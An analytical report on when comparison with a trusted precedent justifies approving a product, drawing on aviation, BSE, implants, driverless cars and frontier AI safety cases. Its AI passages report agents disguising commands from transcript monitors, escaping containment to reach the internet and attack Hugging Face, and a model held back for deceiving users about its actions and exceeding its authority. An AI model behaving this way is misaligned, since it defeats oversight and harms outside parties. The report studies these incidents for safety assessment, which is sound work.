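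Monitors that read transcripts depend on the transcripts being accurate. METR found that agents had disguised some of their commands in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its monitors see. Both statements may be true if OpenAI keeps a separate record, but the difference matters because the company now relies heavily on monitoring.

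### OpenAI's proposal for safety cases

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents, ideally safety cases, before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* and the blogger thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* describe the guidelines in more detail.

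| Part of the case | What the developer would do |
|---|---|
| Evidence on behaviour | Check training tasks for ways to cheat, test the model's conduct, and track whether it recognises that it is in a test |
| Evidence on containment | Have models attack the sandbox and every service they could touch, then fix the weaknesses |
| Monitoring | Watch runs live, pause them automatically if necessary, and keep records that nobody can alter |
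| Approval | Obtain the agreement of the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist |
| Recorded dissent | Write down objections and "pre-mortems", which imagine that the run has failed and ask why |
| Residual risks | Give a complete account of the risks that remain |

OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. By this account, unknown failure modes are the main obstacle. Unlike an aircraft manufacturer, which can examine a finished design before anyone flies it, an AI developer is writing a safety case for a model whose abilities will change during the training run.

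The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the use of a model inside or outside the company. They would have applied to the training runs in May, when agents first left notes and reached the internet. It is less clear that they would have applied to the July attack, which happened during a test of a model's abilities.

thezvi thinks that the plan would be far better than current practice but worries about its "enumeration pattern". A developer that lists risks and answers them one by one can complete every entry and still miss the one that causes the accident. This is a fair criticism of the section on residual risks, since nobody can show that a list of unknown dangers is complete. The pre-mortems and the attacks on the sandbox are more promising, because they ask people and models to look for new failures. Automatic pauses can also limit the damage from a failure that nobody has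 listed, provided that the monitor recognises something as wrong.

The blogger also wants an attempted breach to count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it or the model gives up. A company that counts only successful escapes would have the same record after a thousand failed attempts as after none.

The proposal also leaves open what should happen when a developer cannot make its case. Sean Heelan, whom thezvi quotes, says OpenAI assumes its training must go ahead and tries to minimise incidents, whereas outsiders expect a guarantee that the training will not interfere with their systems. thezvi replies that some interference may be acceptable if the damage is limited and the company pays for it, but that the situation is very different if the damage could be unlimited. Heelan's view is closer to a safety case, which starts by presuming the system unsafe.

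### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September, OpenAI scrapped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, less than a month after it began rolling out GPT-6 Astra. According to passages quoted by thezvi, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the new model was more deceptive and did not always tell users truthfully what it had or had not done. Jain said it was also more likely to exceed its authority, by continuing without permission and sometimes using outside tools even when this might be unsafe.

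OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after comparing it with its predecessor. Refusing a model on the basis of a comparison can take less evidence than approving one. OpenAI needed only a reliable sign that the new model was worse in a way that mattered. Approving it because it resembled the older model would have required showing that the older model was safe enough and that none of the differences added serious risk. Even if the scores had matched, both models could have shared a fault that neither test measured.

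The refusal was possible only because someone had thought to measure deception and scope. OpenAI had known since at least July that models sometimes acted without permission, and was building tests from such incidents. Those tests can stop a known fault from returning in a later model, but they do not show how many faults the company has yet to notice.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision as normal business, because the model would not have been good for users. The company hopes to train the same base model further. That is reasonable if the fault came from the last stage of training, but the next version will need new tests because further training can also introduce faults.

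### Developments since October 2026

OpenAI resumed training its most capable models on 1 October, without access to the live internet. It gives them stored copies of web pages instead, and says it will do so until better safeguards justify wider access. Engadget notes that the company has not said what those safeguards would be. Without a stated threshold, outsiders will find it hard to judge whether a later decision to reconnect the models is based on evidence or just on a few months without an incident.

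Anthropic had begun restricting its newest models' internet access two weeks before OpenAI's announcement, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had earlier doubted whether full separation would be worth the burden for a company acting alone. He argued that research teams would practically have to move into the data centres. OpenAI's stored web pages avoid some of that difficulty, but models trained on them may behave differently when they use live websites.

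David Robinson, who had overseen safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's major launches, resigned in October. According to Asianet Newsable, he thinks the company's habit of releasing systems and learning from the results "guarantees periodic failures". He wants AI companies to adopt the layers of protection found in nuclear power plants and busy airports. In July, OpenAI had drawn the opposite lesson from its long-running model, saying that the experience reinforced the value of gradual deployment. Learning from failures works when each one is small and somebody notices it quickly, but OpenAI did not connect its agents with the Hugging Face attack until nine days after it began.

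By November OpenAI had moved some way towards Robinson's position. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. It also accepts that the company "should not rely on sandboxing alone". The reviews cover both the model and its safeguards, so they are broader than the September guidelines.

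Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, then proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), published on 1 December. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before a model passed each limit. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity would also miss the persistence that set the July research model apart. The proposal does not settle who would enforce the limits.

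Anthropic has delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, a decision it says was unrelated to any security incident.

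## When a comparison justifies approval and when a missing mechanism counts as evidence

In all nine cases, people judged a new product or activity at least partly by comparing it with something they already trusted. The first table lists the comparisons and how they turned out.

| Case | Reference | Difference that mattered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nimrod | Its own thirty years of flying | Air-to-air refuelling beside a hot duct | Fourteen deaths |
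| British beef | Sheep with scrapie | BSE could infect people | 178 deaths |
| Genetically modified food | Conventional crops | New proteins, such as the Brazil-nut allergen | No proven harm to health from products on sale |
| Hips and mesh | Older implants, some already withdrawn | Untested combinations; a new place in the body | Many repeat operations |
| AI medical devices | Older software, some without AI | A new task, with new ways to miss disease | Few recalls, though errors are hard to see |
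| Driverless cars | Human drivers | Shared software and remote assistants | Fewer injury crashes, some new failures |
| Cyber inability template | Apprentices without the AI model | Attacks that no human requests | No longer works for the leading models |
| gpt-oss | Models already released | Nobody can recall downloaded copies | Released; effect on misuse unknown |
| AI agents under test | A tested sandbox, perhaps earlier models | Persistence, and cooperation between agents | Break-in at Hugging Face |

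The second table covers what people knew when they decided, how hard they had looked, and whether they could have noticed and reversed a mistake.

| Case | Knowledge of mechanisms | Search for faults | Monitoring | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nimrod | Duct listed, fuel route missed | Weak | Leaks seen, trend ignored | Yes, by grounding the fleet |
| British beef | Kuru known, species barrier unpredictable | Few experiments by 1989 | Slow | Not for people already infected |
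| Genetically modified food | Good for known toxins and allergens | Fairly strong | Weak for small effects | Mostly |
| Hips and mesh | Wear known, pelvic mechanics poorly understood | Laboratory tests, few trials | Good registries for hips | Only by surgery |
| AI medical devices | Many failure modes known | Small accuracy studies | Weak | Yes for software, not for missed tumours |
| Driverless cars | Good for single cars, weaker for fleets | Strong | Strong | Yes, by update or pause |
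| Cyber inability template | Known attacks only | Depends on the testers | Promised after release | Only if nobody can download the model |
| gpt-oss | Main routes to misuse listed | Strong | Little | No |
| AI agents under test | Escape foreseen, cooperation not | Weak, judging by later tests | Alarms misread | Tests yes, break-in no |

Organisations often knew about the difference that turned out to matter, but did not know it was dangerous. The RAF knew it had fitted refuelling equipment, and DePuy knew which features it had combined in the ASR hip. Beef was an exception, because in 1989 nobody could have said which species the BSE agent could infect.

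The four cases with the worst outcomes all had warnings: fuel leaks and a ruptured duct, a sick cat, data from a foreign hip registry, and a security alert in June 2026. Some came in time to help. If the RAF had grounded and repaired the Nimrods in 2004, fourteen people would probably have lived. But by the time the cat fell ill in 1990, many of the people who later died of variant CJD had probably already eaten infected beef.

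Genetically modified food and driverless cars have the best records, and the developers of both tested the differences from existing practice as well as comparing the two. But two cases are too few to show that the tests are the reason, and the crops might have been just as safe without them.

### Knowing why the reference is safe

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes the usual form of an argument from analogy, in which two things share some known features, one has a further feature, and so the other probably has it too. In an application to approve a medical device, the further feature is safety.

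Counting shared features doesn't show whether a comparison is sound. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid noted that other planets orbit the sun and turn on an axis as the Earth does, and that several have moons, so he thought it "not unreasonable" that they were inhabited. John Stuart Mill objected that people knew too little about the properties that might matter. A shared feature can also count against the conclusion. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, and Mars is frozen too, but cold makes life less likely. Mars was probably a better home for life 3.5 billion years ago, when it was warmer and less like Antarctica.

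Mary Hesse proposed in 1966 that an analogy supports an inference only if the shared features are causally connected to the inferred feature and nobody has shown an essential difference between the two cases. Paul Bartha's 2010 account is similar but easier to apply. The person making the argument first explains what produces the result in the familiar case, which identifies the critical features. A critic then checks whether the new case lacks any of them.

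Bartha's test adds an explanation of why the reference is safe, which the four premises of an argument from precedent leave implicit. For the school stage, that explanation would show that the leg locks are critical. In 1989 nobody could give such an explanation for scrapie, because nobody knew what protected people who ate infected sheep.

AI models are more like scrapie than like the stage. Lee and colleagues point out that nobody can yet explain causally how large neural networks work internally. A developer may know that its older model rarely helps with dangerous requests without knowing which parts of the training caused this, so it cannot be sure that the slightly different training of a new model includes those parts.

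Both philosophers' tests also leave out unknown failure modes. Hesse asks only that nobody has shown an essential difference, and Bartha asks whether critical features are known to be missing. The economist John Maynard Keynes used the term "neutral analogy" for features of the familiar case when nobody knows whether the new case has a counterpart. An applicant who lists only similarities and differences omits these features, and an unknown failure mode would be among them.

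The gap does little harm in science, where an analogy usually only has to show that an idea deserves a test. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory. He suggested that metal points might attract lightning too, and wrote, "Let the experiment be made." In 1934 a pharmacologist noticed that a new compound, meperidine, made mice curve their tails as morphine did. He guessed that it might also relieve pain, and the compound was tested on rats, rabbits and dogs before it was tested on people. The comparison of BSE with scrapie was good enough to justify a test, but ministers wrongly treated it as a test result.

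The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers Hesse's demand for a causal connection too strict, since Franklin knew of no such connection and was still right. A strong statistical association can sometimes replace an explanation. In safety work, the equivalent is a long record of use. People can reasonably trust a product that has worked well for years, even if nobody fully understands it, as long as the product and its use stay the same.

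### What an unsuccessful search proves

The statement "nobody knows of a way this product would cause harm" can follow a thorough search or no search at all. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, shows how much difference this makes. Let *h* be the chance that a product has a serious hidden fault, and *d* the chance that a search would find the fault if it existed. If the search never raises a false alarm and finds nothing, the chance of a fault falls to

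*h*(1 − *d*) / (*h*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *h*)

If 100 of 1,000 products have a serious hidden fault, a search that catches 90% of faults finds 90 of them. Of the 910 products that pass, 10 are dangerous, or about 1.1%. A search that catches 20% of faults passes 980 products, of which 80 are dangerous, or about 8.2%. Without any search, 10% are dangerous. In all three cases, applicants for the remaining products can truthfully write that nobody knows of a fault.

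False alarms weaken the evidence from a clean result. If a search that catches 20% of real faults also flags 20% of safe products, a clean result gives no information and the chance of a fault stays at 10%. With the better search, the same false alarm rate would only raise the remaining chance from 1.1% to about 1.4%.

A good comparison lowers the chance of a fault before anyone searches for one. Medical devices cleared by comparison have roughly one serious recall for every seventy clearances. If that were the true rate of serious faults, the weak search would leave about a 1.1% chance of one, the same as the strong search leaves for the unfamiliar product. This helps explain why comparison works for thermometers. But the low starting rate applies only to products that belong with the safe majority, which did not include an all-metal hip whose predecessors included three failed hips.

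In February 1989, the search for human cases of BSE had almost no chance of finding any, even if people had been infected, because the incubation period is long. The lack of cases should therefore have barely changed opinion about the risk to people. The blood tests on the Brazil-nut soybean were much more likely to detect a hazard if one existed. OpenAI's search for escape routes before it restarted its tests in July 2026 was evidently weak.

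Repeating a weak search helps if the attempts are independent. Ten independent searches that each catch 20% of faults would together catch about 89%. But repeated searches often miss the same faults. If the method can never detect half of all serious faults, repeating it cannot bring the chance of a hidden fault below about 5.3%.

### How powerful a search of an AI model can be

The power of a search for faults in an AI model depends first on effort, such as the malicious training that OpenAI gave gpt-oss before testing it. It also depends on how closely the test resembles real use, including how long the model works, which tools it has and how many copies run together. Random requests will usually miss rare faults, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere.

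Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that red-teaming and random testing provide "very low confidence" when nobody understands how a system works. Testers measure what the model did in the test, but they have no established theory for predicting from that what it will do for customers.

A developer could estimate the power of its search by planting faults in copies of the model and asking testers who know nothing about them to look. If the testers find 18 of 20, the best estimate of the power is 90%, but with so few faults it could plausibly be as low as 68%. At 68%, a search that found nothing would lower the chance of a fault from 10% to about 3.4%. The power is probably lower for natural faults, since they may include kinds that nobody thought to plant.

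Ruling out a mechanism by design is much stronger evidence of safety than failing to find one. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of people who fear that a civil nuclear power station could explode like a bomb. An engineer can answer that the core does not contain enough fissile material for such an explosion. This is a better answer than saying that one is very unlikely, because it holds for every sequence of accidents, including those nobody has thought of.

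This kind of argument can be made for some AI products. Radiology software that can output only items from a fixed list cannot invent a new diagnosis, although it can still pick the wrong item. An AI agent on a computer with no network connection cannot break into a company over the internet. The developer then has to prove that no connection exists, which is much easier than predicting everything the agent might do. OpenAI wrongly believed it had contained its agents, so the proof has to cover every service the agents can reach.

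### What a clean record is worth

When a product has a long record, an assessor can use Bayes' rule to work out how much confidence the record justifies. The usual calculation needs a starting probability for every possible failure rate. Nobody can justify a full set of these probabilities for a driverless car, and when the record shows few or no failures, the result depends heavily on the ones the assessor chose.

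Conservative Bayesian inference, developed by researchers at City, University of London, and elsewhere, requires less. The assessor states only beliefs they can defend, and the calculation finds the least favourable conclusion consistent with them. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to driverless cars. Suppose that before any road tests an assessor is 90% confident that a car's death rate is a hundredth of the human rate, and wants to be 95% sure that the car is at least as safe as human drivers.

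The remaining 10% of doubt could mean many things. The least favourable is that the car is only just worse than a human driver, because a good record takes longest to rule that out. If *θ* is the starting confidence, *p* the human death rate per mile and *n* the number of miles without a death, the final confidence is approximately

*θ* / (*θ* + (1 − *θ*)e^(−*pn*))

A car just worse than a human driver has about a 47% chance of covering 69 million miles without a death. For an assessor who starts with 90% confidence, the formula gives 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.47), or 95%, after that many miles without a death. The 3/*n* rule requires 275 million miles for the same claim. But an assessor who starts with only 10% confidence needs 476 million miles under the formula.

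The saving therefore comes entirely from the starting confidence, which somebody has to justify. Zhao and colleagues suggest using the history of similar systems that passed similar checks, and simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by traditional methods. Language model developers have little of either. The method also requires far more miles when there have been deaths. In an example with 43 deaths, it requires 79 billion miles to support a claim for which RAND's method requires 5 billion.

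### What a change does to the record

IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, accepts past use as evidence only if the system and the conditions are identical. In *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) suggest this is arguably too harsh, because small changes rarely cause a large loss of reliability. At the other extreme, an operator may count the whole record as if nothing had changed, as many people did with the Nimrod aircraft.

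Conservative inference allows something in between. Suppose the car has driven 69 million miles without a death, and the company moves it to another city or installs a new version of its software. The number of further miles it must drive without a death depends on how confident the assessor is that the new situation is no worse than the old one.

| Confidence that the new situation is no worse | Further miles needed |
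|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

The last figure is more than the 69 million miles needed in the first city because the assessor has a weaker starting point. They originally had 90% confidence that the car met a very strict target, but after the change they have only an 80% belief that things have not got worse.

An even longer record in the first city can eventually reduce confidence in the second, after roughly 500 million miles in the examples given by Salako and colleagues. By then the least favourable explanation is that the car was exceptionally well suited to the first city, which is little evidence of how it would perform in the second. The assessor has claimed too little to rule this explanation out. Evidence about why the two cities are alike, such as data on weather and traffic, would help more than another 500 million miles in the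 first one.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives a rough idea of how much to discount old evidence. In its example, a car that has driven in a city in autumn and winter is about to drive there in spring and summer. Adverse conditions make up 9% of driving situations in the new season, down from 14%, and the assessor is 90% confident that the risk is no higher. Yet 1,000 old situations without a failure are worth about 120 new ones, a discount of almost nine-tenths for a change that probably makes driving safer. The paper keeps the car's software the same and leaves updates for later work, although AI developers change their software all the time.

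Some changes deserve more confidence than others. Salako and colleagues give the example of adding an independent safety monitor to an otherwise unchanged system. If the monitor can only stop dangerous actions, the new system should be safe wherever the old one was. An AI developer could make the same argument after adding a filter to an existing model, but not after retraining it, because retraining can alter any behaviour. Even the monitor might not help, since safety equipment occasionally creates new dangers.

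### Doubt about the safety case itself

A safety case may be wrong, and this possibility can outweigh the risk that it calculates. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, suppose that a safety case puts the chance of an accident at one in a billion per flight and that assessors are 99% sure it is right. If it is wrong, the chance could be as high as one in a thousand. The highest average risk consistent with this is

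0.99 × 0.000000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00001

That is one in 100,000, or ten thousand times the claimed figure, and almost all of it comes from the 1% of doubt. Reducing the claimed risk to one in ten billion would make no practical difference.

A fallback argument helps more. In a workshop talk, Strigini (2025) pointed out that a safety analysis often contains facts that would support a weaker claim if the main one failed. In his example, assessors are 90% sure that the risk is one in ten million, but it could be one in a hundred if they are wrong, so the overall figure is about one in a thousand. If they are also 90% sure that the risk is at most one in 10,000 even if the main claim is wrong, the overall figure falls to about one in 9,000.

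Accident-free use also reduces the doubt, but slowly. According to Bishop and colleagues, if assessors start 80% sure of a risk of one in 100,000, it takes about 1,000 uneventful missions before they can put the risk at one in 10,000. It therefore makes sense to start small. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes the approval of a new aircraft this way. The test flights, perhaps 1,000 of them, cannot support a claim about the tens of millions of flights a successful type will make, but they may support one about the first six months with a few aircraft. Those months then support a claim about a larger fleet. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (2022), Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini propose introducing new systems in general this way.

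A staged release works only if the early stages would reveal the fault. Following a hundred people with a new hip implant for six months cannot reveal faults that appear after five years. The records also need enough detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that can intervene when a driverless car is about to do something unsafe. The monitor can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by not intervening when it should. If the log counts failures without recording which kind occurred, assessors may reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to be cautious. A log of interventions is not enough either, because when the car brakes and no crash follows, someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking to know whether it was necessary.

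### The dispute over precaution

The case for precaution is strongest when a mistake would be serious and hard to reverse. Proof of harm may come only after thousands of people have been exposed. Britain banned cattle offal several years before anyone could prove that BSE infected people.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein criticizes the strong form of precaution, which forbids a product until someone proves it is safe. He argues that refusal carries risks too, so a rule against all serious risks forbids both approval and refusal. Every product has failure modes nobody has found, including the products people would use instead. A ban on driverless taxis, for example, would leave their passengers relying on human drivers. The victims of a refusal are also harder to identify than those of a bad approval, so they are easy to forget.

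An example with invented figures shows when delay is worthwhile. Suppose a new driving system would prevent 100 injuries a month, but a weak search has left an 8.2% chance of a hidden fault that would injure 5,000 people before anyone stopped it. If the system is approved now, the fault will cause an average of 410 injuries. A two-month delay would allow a better search that catches 90% of such faults, which reduces that average to 41. The delay would also lead to 200 injuries that the system would have prevented, for a total of 241, which is still fewer than 410.

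Now suppose that good monitoring would stop the fault after 500 injuries. Immediate approval would then lead to an average of 41 injuries, compared with about 204 if approval is delayed. The chance of a fault is the same in both versions, but the right decision changes because people can detect the fault sooner and stop it.

Sunstein's objection is therefore convincing against a general demand for proof of safety, but less so against a temporary limit or a better test. It is also weaker for harms without a clear upper limit, such as a pandemic that an AI model might help someone start. Nobody can reliably estimate the probability or the damage of such a harm, so averages are almost meaningless. Preventing the harm by design, or keeping the ability to withdraw the model, is then much more useful than a slightly more precise estimate.

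### Why failed comparisons are the ones people remember

The nine cases are not a random sample. People study the Nimrod and the ASR hip because they failed. Products that worked, such as a thermometer approved because it resembled an older one, don't lead to public inquiries. Suppose regulators approve 1,000 products by comparison and 15 turn out badly. In a book about ten of the failures and two of the successes, comparison would appear to fail most of the time, although its actual failure rate is 1.5%.

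The opposite bias also exists, because if a comparison fails and nobody notices, as can happen with software that misses tumours, it counts as a success.

Hindsight also makes the important difference look more obvious than it was. An engineer reviewing the Nimrod in 2004 had to consider every change to the aircraft without knowing which three would start a fire.

The cases can therefore show how comparisons fail, but not how often. To estimate the rate, researchers need complete records, such as the FDA's database of clearances, and a way to find unreported failures. The conditions below are based mostly on the reasoning about causes, searches and records, and the cases illustrate them.

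### Conditions for relying on a comparison

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest judging a decision by how much harm it could do before anyone notices it was wrong, and by whether people could then recover. Combining these two criteria with the quality of the comparison gives three levels of reliance.

| Level | Conditions |
|---|---|
| The comparison is enough | The reference has a good measured record and would still win approval today. People know why it is safe, or the new product is practically identical and has the same use. Somebody has tested every difference that affects safety. A mistake would show quickly and be easy to correct. |
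| It is enough with limits and monitoring | The reference is good, but some differences are untested or the record covers only some conditions. Early use would probably reveal a fault while the damage was still small. Somebody has stated what would stop the product and has the power to stop it. |
| It is not enough | The reference has failed or nobody has measured its safety, or the new product differs in a way that could matter and nobody has searched hard for faults. The same applies if serious harm would appear late or be impossible to reverse. |

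At the lowest level, approval may still be possible, but it needs direct evidence about the new product. For the ASR hip, that would have meant a trial of the finished implant. For an AI model with strong hacking skills, it means having capable models attack the sandbox, and making an argument from the sandbox's design about what the model can reach.

The doors of a new railway carriage belong at the highest level if they are the same as the old carriage's. Waymo's cars on mapped city streets fit the middle level because they have a long record there and the company can pause its service within minutes. Their first months on freeways also fit the middle level, but with much tighter limits, because the city record covered few of the same hazards. An AI model that anyone can download cannot qualify for the middle level because nobody can withdraw it. If its abilities are dangerous and new,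 a comparison with weaker models is not enough to justify approval.

A product can be at different levels for different hazards, as the invented model Small was for cyberattacks and biological weapons. Its level can also change after approval. After Waymo changed its software in August 2025, the company's long record was still good evidence about the brakes but not about how the cars behaved around school buses.

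Some cases remain hard under any such scheme. In 1989, vaccines made with cattle serum did not meet the conditions for relying on the comparison with scrapie, but withdrawing them at once could also have led to deaths. The best course was probably to keep vaccinating while manufacturers changed their source of serum as fast as they could.
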